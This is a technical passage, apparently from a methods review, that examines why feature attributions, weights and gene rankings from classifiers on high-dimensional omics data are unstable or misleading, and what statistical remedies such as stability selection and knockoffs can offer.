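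Integrated gradients need a baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. Gene expression has no obvious equivalent. The average patient is a convenient choice, but then a gene at its average level gets an attribution of zero however large its weight is. An unlucky baseline can also hide a strong effect. With the function $|x_1|$ and a baseline of −1, a patient with a value of +1 has an attribution of 0 because the output is the same at both points. Averaging over many baselines makes this less likely.

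### Limits on what attributions can establish

A feature can have a positive attribution even when raising it would lower the score, although many people assume otherwise. In a one-gene example, the baseline is 0 and the patient's value is 2. Model A outputs $x/2$. Model B's output rises from 0 to 3 as the gene goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 2 for each further unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the patient's value, so any complete method gives the gene an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase from the patient's value raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B.

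Bilodeau and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. An analyst wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output behaves when one feature changes within a certain range around the patient. The theorem requires that some of the baseline lies outside that range and that the class of possible models contains enough piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do. Under these conditions, for every complete and linear method and every rule for interpreting its attributions,

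$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Coin tossing already achieves 1. The proof changes the model far from the patient, which can give the feature any attribution without affecting the model's behaviour near the patient.

The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients but has exceptions. In a linear model, the attributions identify the behaviour correctly. The gradient is also reliable if the change in the feature is small enough. And the theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, while training might favour simpler ones. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well attributions predicted whether a feature should go up or down to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all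 the tests. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 model evaluations would be enough to check ten features for a small effect, with no false alarms and more than 90% of real effects detected, if the model's output can't change too abruptly. For a single gene, an analyst can vary its value and plot the patient's score. The theorem does not cover permutation importance or rule out using attributions for other purposes, such as a rough ranking over many patients. But a SHAP value for one patient is weak evidence about how that patient's score would change if the gene's value changed.

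### PatternLocal

None of these methods removes suppressors, the features that only cancel noise. In the linear formulas, a suppressor with a large weight gets a large permutation importance and large attributions. PatternLocal, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced, applies the idea of an activation pattern around one sample at a time:

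1. Approximate the network near the sample by a linear model with weights $w$. The method LIME does this by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the sample.
2. Apply the linear model to real training samples $x$, giving more weight to those near the sample in question. This yields outputs $\tilde y=w^\top x$.
3. For each feature, compute its weighted covariance with those outputs and divide by their variance plus a penalty $\lambda$:

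$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda}.$$

In one example, the data come from two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a noise source $d$. The class is positive when the signals have the same sign. The measured features are $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, so $x_3$ contains only noise and acts as a suppressor. The score $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$ cancels the noise and equals $s_1s_2$. Its gradient is $(s_2,\;s_1,\;s_1-s_2)$. For a sample with $s_1=1$ and $s_2=-1$, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor has the largest value. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance of the features gives (−1, 1, 0), which correctly sets the suppressor's value to zero.

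This calculation uses the covariance of the whole dataset, so it holds only for a wide neighbourhood. If the signals and the noise all have a variance of 1, and the training samples are weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the features vary together differently within the neighbourhood and the pattern becomes proportional to (−1, 1, 1). In a very narrow neighbourhood, the pattern returns to the gradient, (−1, 1, 2). The width of the neighbourhood is therefore a compromise between following the network closely and removing suppressors.

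Gjølbye and colleagues tested it on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 artificial 64-by-64-pixel images. Each image contains Tetris-like shapes hidden in noise, and the pixels of the shapes are the correct answer. In one task the class depends on the position and type of shape, in another it depends on the combination of two shapes' signs (an exclusive-or problem), and in a third the shapes move and rotate. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels vary together, which turns background pixels into suppressors. All the networks classified at least 90% of the test images correctly.

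PatternLocal located the shapes much better than LIME, integrated gradients and the other attribution methods in the exclusive-or and moving-shape tasks, except when the moving shapes were in smooth noise. There, simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the network, did as well or better. The comparison also favoured PatternLocal because the researchers tuned the methods' settings on validation images with known answers, and PatternLocal had more settings to tune than most of its competitors. An analyst couldn't tune the method this way on real gene data, because nobody has the correct answers.

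A test on brain scans with artificial lesions is closer to omics data, because it had 16,384 pixels and only 2,500 training images. The researchers grouped the pixels into larger patches, then measured how far the importance would have to move to match the true lesions. PatternLocal scored 0.166 and integrated gradients 0.101, where lower is better. When the researchers counted only areas with an importance above 0.9, PatternLocal improved to 0.102 and integrated gradients worsened to 0.166. Integrated gradients still placed a smaller share of importance outside the lesions on average (54% against 83%), although their results varied greatly between images.

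In a typical omics study, the main obstacle is the need for training samples near each patient. With 40 patients and 20,000 genes, no patient has neighbours close enough to be useful, so the analyst would first have to reduce the genes to a small number of groups.

### When a striking feature looks important

Attributions may also reflect how conspicuous a feature is in a sample more than what the model learned about it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with networks that distinguish cats from dogs. They used three training sets. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a clue to the class. In the second, half the images of each class had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. In the third, no image had it.

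The two groups of networks learned different things. Those trained with the informative watermark had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar test images but only 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer indicated the class. Those trained with the uninformative watermark scored 0.89 on both sets of images.

The attributions barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance inside the watermark area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when a test image had the watermark and about 1 when it didn't, however they had trained the network. Across the five attribution methods, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3%.

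They then reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with two of the methods, including a version of SHAP, the watermark now reduced the importance of its area in all three settings, and with integrated gradients it did so in two of the three. The linear formula $w_j(x_j-b_j)$ may explain this. If the baseline is zero, a pixel with a high value gets a large attribution even when its weight is ordinary, and reversing the code gives the watermark's pixels low values.

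Some of the importance in the uninformative setting may be correct, because a network may need the watermarked pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it. The study also took absolute values, which discard whether the watermark raised or lowered the output. The signed total over the area might have separated the networks better. But absolute attribution maps are common, and here they could not reliably distinguish a network that used a misleading clue from one that didn't. Testing the networks on images without the clue revealed the problem directly.

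The study covered only images, one network design and default settings, so its percentages don't transfer to gene expression. Standardisation should reduce the problem in a ranking over many patients, because it gives all genes the same spread. It doesn't help with a single patient, where a gene with an extreme value can have a large attribution despite a modest weight.

### A layer of weights for a trained network

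A recent method returns to weights but attaches exactly one to each feature. Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, add a small layer in front of a trained network:

1. Freeze all the weights of the network.
2. Multiply each feature by its own new weight $c_j$, which starts at 1 and can't become negative.
3. Train only these new weights to reduce the classification error plus an L1 penalty.
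4. Rank the features by their final $c_j$.

A linear model shows what the new weights measure. Take uncorrelated, standardised features and the squared error in place of the classification error. Shrinking feature $j$ by the factor $c_j$ increases the error by $(1-c_j)^2w_j^2$, and the penalty adds $\lambda c_j$. The sum is smallest at

$$c_j=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\lambda}{2w_j^2}\right).$$

The features again rank by absolute weight, except that all those with $w_j^2$ below $\lambda/2$ tie at zero. For the function $|x_1|$ the result is $1-\lambda/2$, the same as for a linear gene with a weight of 1, so the method detects effects that Olden's product misses. It also avoids the problem of large first-layer weights that cancel later in the network, because the error depends on the network's output. But a feature can still score low because it has a near-copy. If two features are exact copies,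 the penalty can push the one with the smaller effect in the frozen network to zero.

In tests with known answers, the method and the other methods all found both relevant features of an exclusive-or problem with 50 features every time. On a harder dataset, with 30 informative features among 100, 90.6% of the method's top 30 features were correct. Integrated gradients and the other methods that explain a trained network reached 96% to 99%, and a similar layer trained together with the network reached 100%.

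Suwa and colleagues also applied it to liver data with 48 samples and 22,284 gene expression features, repeating the analysis on 15 overlapping subsets of the samples. The Jaccard index (shared features divided by all features in either list) between two of its top-100 lists averaged 0.472, which corresponds to about 64 shared features. The best of the other methods for trained networks averaged 0.263, or about 42 shared features. Over the whole ranking, however, the average rank correlation between subsets was only 0.090, against 0.60 to 0.65 for those methods, probably because most features end up with nearly equal weights and their order is close to arbitrary. On breast cancer data with six classes, the results were less stable by every measure. Suwa and colleagues attribute this to the layer's single weight per feature, since a gene may matter for one class and not for another. Neither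 dataset has a known correct ranking, so the overlap shows only that the method tends to select the same genes each time.

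## Rankings when features far outnumber samples

A linear classifier trained on measurements of 20,000 genes in 100 patients has 200 times as many weights as patients. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore classify every training patient correctly, and the gene ranking depends on which set the training procedure returns.

### Many perfect fits

Let $X$ be the table of measurements, with one row per patient and one column per gene, each gene measured from its mean. Apart from the constant $b$, the patients' scores are $Xw$. The 100 rows span at most 99 directions, so at least 19,901 independent directions $z$ satisfy $Xz=0$. For each of them,

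$$X(w+z)=Xw.$$

Adding $z$ to the weights can completely change the ranking of the genes without changing any training patient's score. Even the sign of a single weight can change. If an analyst changes one gene's weight from +5 to −5, they can almost always adjust the other 19,999 weights to keep every training score exactly the same, because those genes span the same 99 directions as the full set.

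An L2 penalty singles out one solution. Split the weights into a part $v$, which is a combination of the patients' expression profiles (the rows of $X$), and a part $z$ at right angles to all of them. The second part has no effect on the training scores but adds $\lambda\sum_j z_j^2$ to the penalty, so the best solution has $z=0$. Each weight is therefore a weighted sum of that gene's own values in the patients:

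$$w_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i x_{ij}.$$

One number per patient, $\alpha_i$, determines all 20,000 weights. For logistic regression we can find these numbers by setting the derivative of the total loss plus the penalty to zero:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{y_i-p_i}{2\lambda},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of disease. Patients with large prediction errors count most. With a weak penalty, nearly all the errors are close to zero, and a few patients near the boundary between the classes supply most of every gene's weight. One mislabelled patient can then reorder the whole list.

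### How the penalty changes the order

With a very strong penalty, the weights shrink towards zero and every $p_i$ approaches one half, if the classes are the same size. Each sick patient then has an error of +½ and each healthy patient −½, so

$$w_j\approx\frac{n}{8\lambda}\,(\bar x_j^{+}-\bar x_j^{-}).$$

When the penalty is high enough, the weights become proportional to the differences between the class means. Unequal class sizes change only the constant of proportionality, provided that the constant $b$ is not penalised. If the genes are standardised, ranking them by absolute weight gives the same order as ranking them by absolute t-statistic, which compares the difference between the two class means with the variation within the classes.

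An example with three genes shows how the ranking changes between the extremes. Genes 1 and 2 have a within-class correlation of 0.8 and mean differences of 1 and 0.2, respectively. Gene 3 is independent of both and has a mean difference of 0.6. All three have a within-class standard deviation of 1. The table gives the weights of a linear discriminant with an L2 penalty, relative to the weight of gene 1.

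| Penalty $\lambda$ | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.22 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Very large | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Gene 2 falls from second place to third, and its sign changes on the way.

Analysts usually choose the penalty $\lambda$ by comparing cross-validated accuracies. With 100 patients, each patient accounts for one percentage point of accuracy, so one borderline patient can change which penalty is chosen, and with it the top genes. On an easy task, many penalties classify every patient correctly, so the choice among them is arbitrary.

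Real genes rise and fall together, so the profiles of similar patients overlap and the ranking of genes depends on the penalty $\lambda$. If all 20,000 genes were independent, any two patients' profiles would be nearly at right angles, the $\alpha_i$ would all have about the same size, and the weights would follow the mean differences at almost any penalty.

An L1 penalty usually keeps at most as many genes as there are patients, even when more genes matter. Bontonou and colleagues caution that the number of genes kept depends heavily on $\lambda$.

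### When almost every gene is informative

The main example in the comparison by Bontonou and colleagues had 1,092 breast tumours, 292 healthy breast samples and 14,373 genes, or about ten genes per sample. The problem would be harder in a study of 100 patients with as many genes.

Around 90% of these genes differed significantly in mean between the classes. Many of the differences may be tiny, because with this many samples a difference of roughly 0.13 standard deviations is enough for an adjusted p-value below 5%. Some may also come from how different projects collected the tissue, since the data combine three sources.

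Weak differences between classes add up quickly. A single gene whose mean differs by half a standard deviation between two equal-sized classes is enough to classify 60% of samples correctly. A hundred independent genes of this kind are enough to classify 99.4% correctly, though correlated genes do less well.

Bontonou and colleagues ranked the genes by integrated gradients and retrained each classifier on only part of the ranking. For logistic regression and an ordinary neural network, the top 10 genes were enough to reach the best accuracy, and so were the 100 lowest-ranked genes. The L1 classifier had given nonzero weight to only about 206 genes, so its 100 lowest-ranked genes all had zero weight, yet it could still separate tumours from healthy tissue when retrained on them. On a harder task with five subtypes of breast cancer, the classifiers needed about 500 top genes, and the accuracy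 gap between high-ranked and low-ranked genes was again small.

They also tested trained classifiers without retraining, by replacing gene values one after another with their averages in healthy tissue. The L1 classifier needed about 70 genes to keep its predictions, whereas the L2 classifier needed about 3,600. The number of genes that seemed to matter therefore differed about fiftyfold between two versions of logistic regression with nearly equal accuracy. The neural network's predictions held when up to 20% of its highest-ranked genes were masked, but masking a small share of the L2 classifier's top genes disrupted its predictions.

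For the same logistic regression, ranking by absolute weight and by integrated gradients also gave clearly different top genes, especially with the L2 penalty. This follows from the linear formula in the previous section, because a gene's integrated gradients score in a tumour is proportional to its absolute weight times its distance from the baseline, which here is the healthy average.

Suppose gene H has a weight of 0.02 and a tumour mean 2 standard deviations from the healthy mean, while gene K has a weight of 0.03 and a tumour mean only 0.5 standard deviations away. If both vary with a standard deviation of 1 among tumours, their average integrated gradients scores are about 0.040 and 0.027. Gene H therefore ranks above gene K by integrated gradients but below it by absolute weight.

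Even with this built-in preference for genes whose means differ, the integrated-gradient rankings from logistic regression and the neural network correlated only about 0.45 with the t-statistic. Three statistical methods that score each gene separately reached about 0.9. The classifiers' correlations were lower on a larger mix of tissues. On that data, the top 100 genes from a third model, a graph neural network, had t-statistics similar to those of randomly chosen genes.

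Classifiers use conditional relations that a t-test misses, so a low correlation with the t-statistic isn't in itself an error. But the extra information didn't produce better short lists of genes here. The neural network did better when Bontonou and colleagues retrained it on genes from a differential-expression test than on genes from its own ranking. They suspect that training reaches perfect accuracy so early that the network doesn't need the genes whose expression differs most.

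### Two decades of unstable signatures

Cancer researchers encountered this problem in the early 2000s, when several groups published gene signatures, short lists of genes whose expression predicts a patient's outcome. The breast cancer lists predicted outcomes but shared almost no genes. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues asked whether differences in patients and laboratory methods explained the lack of overlap. They used one dataset, with 96 patients and 5,852 genes, and one method, which ranked genes by their correlation with survival and kept the top 70.

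Any two groups of 77 patients drawn from the 96 shared at least 58 patients, yet their top-70 gene lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. Drawing the patients with replacement, which better imitates independent studies, reduced the overlap to 12.2 genes. Two random lists would share about one gene, so the rankings contained information, but most of the list still changed from one sample to the next.

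Ein-Dor and colleagues built classifiers from successive blocks of 70 genes and found that seven lower-ranked blocks, between ranks 71 and 770, predicted as well as the top 70 genes.

The cause is mostly sampling error. A correlation measured in $n$ patients has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.11 for 77 patients. The genes in the signature had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, and hundreds of others had correlations only slightly lower, so an error of 0.11 can move a gene hundreds of places in the ranking. Genes unrelated to the disease can also rank highly by chance. Among 20,000 independent genes with no relation to the class, the 50 strongest correlations in 100 patients would range from about 0.3 to 0.4.

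Adding patients makes gene lists more stable, but slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many patients. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* pooled eight breast cancer datasets into 1,418 samples and reached a similar figure for the lists, but found that 200 to 300 samples were enough for two signatures to agree on 90% to 95% of predicted outcomes. A hospital can therefore use a signature to predict outcomes even if its genes shouldn't be interpreted individually.

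In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested gene signatures with no plausible link to cancer, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal and one for social defeat in mice. Both were significantly associated with survival in 295 breast cancer patients. They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the 47 were not significantly better than random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

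They traced most of this to cell division. Fast-growing tumours have worse outcomes, and 58% of the measured genes were correlated with an index of how many cells are dividing. Correcting the data for that index removed nearly all of the association for both published and random signatures. Deleting the known cell-division genes from a signature was not enough, because so many other genes vary with them.

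*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* raises three fair objections: the unrelated signatures had modest effects, Venet and colleagues accepted associations in either direction, and a signature with no biological basis should fail in other cohorts. The last is only partly right. When Venet and colleagues repeated the comparison in a second cohort, about 30% of the 47 signatures beat the best 5% of random sets, against 40% in the first. A shared cause such as cell division carries over to new patients, so random signatures that depend on it will too.

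In pancreatic cancer, testing on independent cohorts filtered out random signatures more effectively. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a test of over five million random signatures. Only 1,138 predicted outcome in all of the first three cohorts, and none of those predicted it in a fourth.

Claims that selected genes are no better than arbitrary ones can also be overstated. *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets* (Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti, 2025) reports that small random subsets match or outperform the full feature set on 28 of 30 datasets. In the paper's table, the subsets matched or beat the full set on only 15 of those and came within 5% on the other 13. Selected lists also did better than random lists of equal length. On leukaemia data, a published list of 51 genes reached 98.6%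 accuracy, against 86% for 51 random genes. Combining several models trained on different random subsets closed much of the gap, but such a combination uses more genes than the selected list.

### Recent tests of stability

Newer models can still produce unstable rankings. *REDE* (2026), a study of nine cohorts and three cancers, argues that the top of a ranking is its least stable part. When hundreds of genes belong to the same tumour programme, a small change in the mix of cells can reorder the top genes while the programme remains detectable. In *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (2025), no gene met the preset stability criterion for permutation importance in breast cancer. A second importance score for the genes had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with permutation importance.

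Having fewer features doesn't guarantee a stable order either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes 50 boosted-tree models trained with different random seeds on a small set of breast tumour measurements. Two of the measurements, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order by SHAP value reversed in 48% of comparisons. Averaging over 50 models gave the same order every time, but it removes only the randomness of training. A new group of patients could still reverse the order.

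The most detailed recent test comes from López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *TabOmics*. TabOmics is a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. It predicts the classes of new samples from labelled samples supplied with them, without further training. It scores each gene by attention, the internal weights with which the network combines a sample's gene values into a prediction. The researchers evaluated these scores on eight gene expression tasks, with 244 to 671 patients and 12,042 to 20,531 genes:

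1. Divide the patients into five folds and set one aside as the test set.
2. Rank the genes using only the other four folds.
3. Train a logistic regression on the top genes and measure its AUROC on the test set.
4. Repeat for each fold and compare the five rankings.

The table converts the Jaccard index of the top-100 lists into an approximate number of shared genes.

| Ranking | Jaccard index | Shared genes in the top 100 | AUROC with the top 50 genes |
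|---|---|---|---|
| F-statistic (a t-test for several classes) | 0.61 | 76 | 0.927 |
| TabPFN-Wide (a similar pretrained network) | 0.38 | 55 | 0.956 |
| TabOmics | 0.34 | 51 | 0.955 |
| Random forest | 0.14 | 25 | 0.949 |
| Random genes | not measured | not measured | 0.884 |

The most stable ranking gave the worst predictions apart from random genes, and the least stable one predicted almost as well as the best, so stability and usefulness need to be tested separately. The F-statistic scores each gene alone, which makes its ranking more stable but also fills the list with genes that carry the same information. These figures probably overstate the stability of every method, because any two training sets shared three quarters of their patients.

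López-García and colleagues also checked the breast cancer rankings against the PAM50 genes, a standard set that defines the subtypes. TabOmics placed an average of 4.8 of these genes in its top 10 in one dataset and 4.2 in another, compared with about 0.03 and 0.02 expected by chance. Because these genes had determined the labels, the researchers treat the result as a positive control and not as biological validation.

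### Why pathway enrichment doesn't validate a ranking

Many papers support a gene ranking with an enrichment analysis, which tests whether the top genes include more members of a known pathway than chance would predict. *engGNN* reports one for Alzheimer's disease. The classifier used gene expression in blood from 204 patients and 530 healthy people. Of the top 1,000 genes, 354 appeared in the pathway database, and 29 of those belonged to the calcium signalling pathway, compared with about 10 expected by chance. The adjusted p-value was 0.00013, and earlier research links calcium signalling to Alzheimer's disease.

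The test depends only on which genes are in the top 1,000, so reversing their ranks would give the same p-value. At best, it supports the list as a group.

The standard p-value also treats genes as if they entered the list independently, while genes in one pathway often rise and fall together. If one gets a high score by chance, others probably will too. For a pathway of $m$ genes, a correlation $c$ between their chances of selection multiplies the variance of the count by

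$$1+(m-1)c.$$

The calcium pathway has 240 genes. If genes are selected independently, the count has a standard deviation of about 3.1, which puts 29 nearly six standard deviations above the expected number. A pairwise correlation of 0.05 between selections raises the standard deviation to about 11, so 29 is then 1.6 standard deviations above. The value 0.05 is an illustration, not an estimate from the Alzheimer's data, but it shows how much the result depends on independence, which the standard test assumes without checking.

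The enrichment could also reflect the gene network that the researchers supplied to engGNN rather than the blood samples. One of the model's two input graphs was a network of gene interactions specific to brain tissue, with about 12 million edges among 22,372 genes. Genes with many connections in this network tend to rank high, as probably happened in the simulation, and they may well belong to signalling pathways that are active in the brain. The brain network did little for prediction. A model that used only that graph had an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.843 for an ordinary neural network.

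*engGNN* counts the well-known pathways as confirmation and describes less expected ones, such as endocrine resistance, as possible new biology, so no pathway could have counted against the ranking either. A better test would be to train the same model on shuffled diagnoses a hundred times and run the enrichment analysis on each ranking. If calcium signalling is often enriched in those rankings too, its enrichment in the original ranking is not evidence of a link to Alzheimer's disease.

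Bontonou and colleagues found a related problem that did not involve graph bias. Different ranking methods produced different enriched gene sets for the same tumours, and several of those sets were connected with cancer. When most genes differ between the classes, many different gene lists can suggest a plausible biological explanation.

### Refitting on shuffled labels

Shuffled labels can also provide a baseline for the weights themselves, as suggested earlier for graph-based networks:

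1. Train the classifier and record each gene's absolute weight.
2. Shuffle the class labels among the patients and leave the gene values alone, which preserves the correlations between genes.
3. Repeat the entire analysis, including standardisation and the choice of penalty, and record the new absolute weights.
4. Do this $B$ times. If a gene's shuffled weight reaches its real one in $k$ of the runs, its p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$.

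With 20,000 genes, a strict correction for multiple testing requires p-values below 0.0000025, and therefore about 400,000 refits. A faster method records only the largest weight of any gene in each shuffled run, then accepts genes whose real weight exceeds 95% of these maxima. 1,000 refits are plenty for this method.

This guarantees that if no gene is related to the class, the chance of accepting even one is about 5%. The guarantee requires that patients be interchangeable apart from their labels. If two hospitals contributed different shares of the sick patients, the analyst should shuffle the labels within each hospital.

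The guarantee is weaker when some genes do matter. Shuffling removes every gene's relation to the class at once, so it doesn't simulate the case where gene 1 is informative and gene 2 is not. A suppressor can pass easily, because its real weight depends on an informative partner that the shuffled data lack. Useful genes may also fail, because random labels are harder to fit than real ones, and at the same weak penalty the shuffled classifiers often have larger weights overall. Dividing each weight vector by its length before the comparison reduces this problem.

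A claim that a gene list is special needs a comparison with random gene lists under the real labels. A test against shuffled labels uses the wrong baseline for that claim, because most random lists would also pass it in data like those of Venet and colleagues.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed a way to turn repeated rankings into a bound on errors in *Stability Selection* (2008). Applied to absolute weights, it works like this:

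1. Draw a random half of the patients.
2. Train the classifier on that half and select the $q$ genes with the largest absolute weights.
3. Repeat, for example 100 times.
4. Keep the genes selected in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs, where $\pi$ is above one half.

The expected number of falsely selected genes is then at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

With 20,000 genes and a threshold of 75%, the bound is 0.25 false genes at 50 selections per run and 4 at 200.

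The reason is easy to see in a version that always uses both halves of each split. Suppose a useless gene is selected in one half with probability $\theta$. The halves contain different patients, so it is selected in both with probability $\theta^2$. A gene selected in a share $\pi$ of all halves must have been selected in both halves of at least a share $2\pi-1$ of the splits. For a useless gene, the probability of this is at most $\theta^2/(2\pi-1)$. If useless genes are selected no more often than they would be at random, $\theta$ is at most $q/p$, and summing the bound over at most $p$ genes gives the formula.

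The weak point is the assumption about $\theta$. The original theorem requires that all useless genes have the same chance of selection and that the method does better than guessing, as *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) and *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) both discuss. A useless gene correlated with a useful one violates the first condition. Shah and Samworth, in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), drop both conditions by instead bounding the number of accepted genes that the method would rarely select from half the patients, whatever those genes do biologically. This protects against genes selected by chance, but a suppressor or a marker of tissue composition that ranks high every time will still be accepted.

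### Grouping correlated genes

Stability selection can also discard useful genes. If two highly correlated genes alternate in the top 50, each appears in about half the runs, and neither reaches a 75% threshold. An analyst can avoid this by first clustering the genes without using the class labels, then treating each cluster's average as a single feature.

Even 100 patients are enough to estimate strong correlations between genes fairly reliably. A true correlation of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04. If 20,000 genes were independent, the largest chance correlation among their 200 million pairs would be only a little above 0.5. Clusters with correlations above 0.8 are therefore much more reproducible than the ranking of the genes inside them.

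Grouping doesn't limit the number of false discoveries by itself, so it works best before one of the other methods.

### Knockoffs and DeepPINK

Knockoffs give each gene its own artificial control. A knockoff is a made-up feature that has the same correlations with the other genes as the original but no information about the class beyond what the real genes contain. The procedure is:

1. Generate a knockoff for every gene without using the class labels.
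2. Train one classifier on the genes and knockoffs together.
3. For each gene, subtract the knockoff's score from the gene's score, for example $W_j=|w_j|-|\tilde w_j|$.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ at which

$$\frac{1+\text{number of genes with }W_j\le -t}{\text{number of genes with }W_j\ge t}\le q,$$

and select the genes with $W_j\ge t$.

For a useless gene, the original and the knockoff are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. We can therefore estimate roughly how many of the large positive values are false by counting the large negative ones. If 40 genes score above the threshold $t$ and 3 score below $-t$, the estimated false share is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%.

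The method guarantees that the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless genes among those selected, is at most $q$. A gene is useless here if it has no conditional association with the class, so a suppressor counts as a correct discovery. At $q=10\%$, the method selects either no genes or at least ten.

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, adapted the method to neural networks. They first fed genes and knockoffs into an ordinary network and found that it rarely detected anything. DeepPINK instead begins with a layer in which each feature meets only its own knockoff. The two have weights $z_j$ and $\tilde z_j$ that start out equal and compete during training, and their weighted sum enters the rest of the network. If $m_j$ is the product of the weight matrices from that point to the output, the statistic is

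$$W_j=(z_jm_j)^2-(\tilde z_jm_j)^2.$$

The factor $m_j$ is essentially Olden's product, so DeepPINK may miss a feature that matters equally in both directions. But a poor score doesn't invalidate the error guarantee, which requires only that swapping a feature with its knockoff reverses the sign of $W_j$. This makes knockoffs one of the few ways to get a defensible list of features from network weights.

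In simulations with 1,000 samples, up to 3,000 features and a target false discovery rate of 20%, DeepPINK's actual rate never exceeded 13%, and it selected at least 95% of the true features. With 3,000 features, the ordinary network with knockoffs selected 43% of the true features when the outcome was linear and 31% when it was a cubic function of a weighted sum. Its false discovery rate exceeded the target in one linear setting, reaching 29%. The linear and cubic outcomes always rose or always fell with each true feature, which suits Olden's product.

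Step 1 is difficult with omics data. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey, explains that the original knockoffs need at least as many samples as features, while the later "model-X" version instead assumes that the joint distribution of the features is known. Lu and colleagues assumed a normal distribution and estimated its structure from the data. For 20,000 genes, that means estimating about 200 million correlations from 100 patients, and a poor estimate of the distribution weakens the guarantee.

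Near-copies reduce power even when the distribution is known. If two genes have a correlation of 0.99 and the analyst treats them alike, each gene's knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.98 with that gene, so the classifier can hardly distinguish the gene from its knockoff. Grouping the genes first helps with both problems, because a few dozen group averages are much easier to model from 100 patients and have fewer near-copies.

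Knockoffs are also generated randomly, so a second set can lead to a different selection from the same patients. *GRIP2* (2026), which includes DeepPINK among its baselines, measures the overlap between repeated selections separately from the false discovery rate. An analyst can check for this by generating 50 sets of knockoffs and reporting how often each group is selected.

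## Labelling important features "up" or "down" by the difference in means

A gene that passes stability tests usually still appears in the results table with a direction label. The score and the label together don't show why the classifier relies on the gene, because the score has no sign and the label reflects a marginal association that doesn't involve the model. A reader who sees "gene 7,312, score 0.031, up" will probably still conclude that the classifier relies on this gene because sick patients have more of it.

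### When the model disagrees with the label

In the earlier example of two correlated genes, gene 2's row would read "score 0.83, up". But its weight is negative, so a higher value lowers the predicted risk if gene 1 stays the same.

A feature with a U-shaped effect has no single direction, so one patient can decide its label, even if it is the most important feature in the model. Suppose a hormone is harmful at both extremes. Ten of 20 sick patients have a value of +2, the other ten have −2, and the healthy patients are all close to 0. The difference in means is about zero. If one of the patients at −2 had been at +2 instead, the mean of the sick group would be 0.2 and the label would be "up".

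Interactions between features can also make the labels arbitrary. *Integration of Differential Gene-combination Search and Gene Set Enrichment Analysis* (Fang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2011) describes pairs of genes that barely differ between the classes individually but separate them well together, because the two genes are correlated differently in each class. For instance, two genes might have a correlation of +0.8 in sick patients and −0.8 in healthy ones, with the same means in both groups. A nonlinear classifier would rank both genes highly, but whether each was labeled "up" or "down" would be random.

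### Labels decided by chance

Even a real difference in means can get the wrong label. Let $\delta$ be the true difference in standard deviations and $n$ the number of patients in each class. The observed difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, so the probability of the wrong sign is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\delta=0.2$ and $n=20$, the standard error is 0.316 and the probability is $\Phi(-0.63)$, or 26%.

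| True difference (standard deviations) | 6 per class | 20 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 38% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 26% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 6% | below 0.1% |
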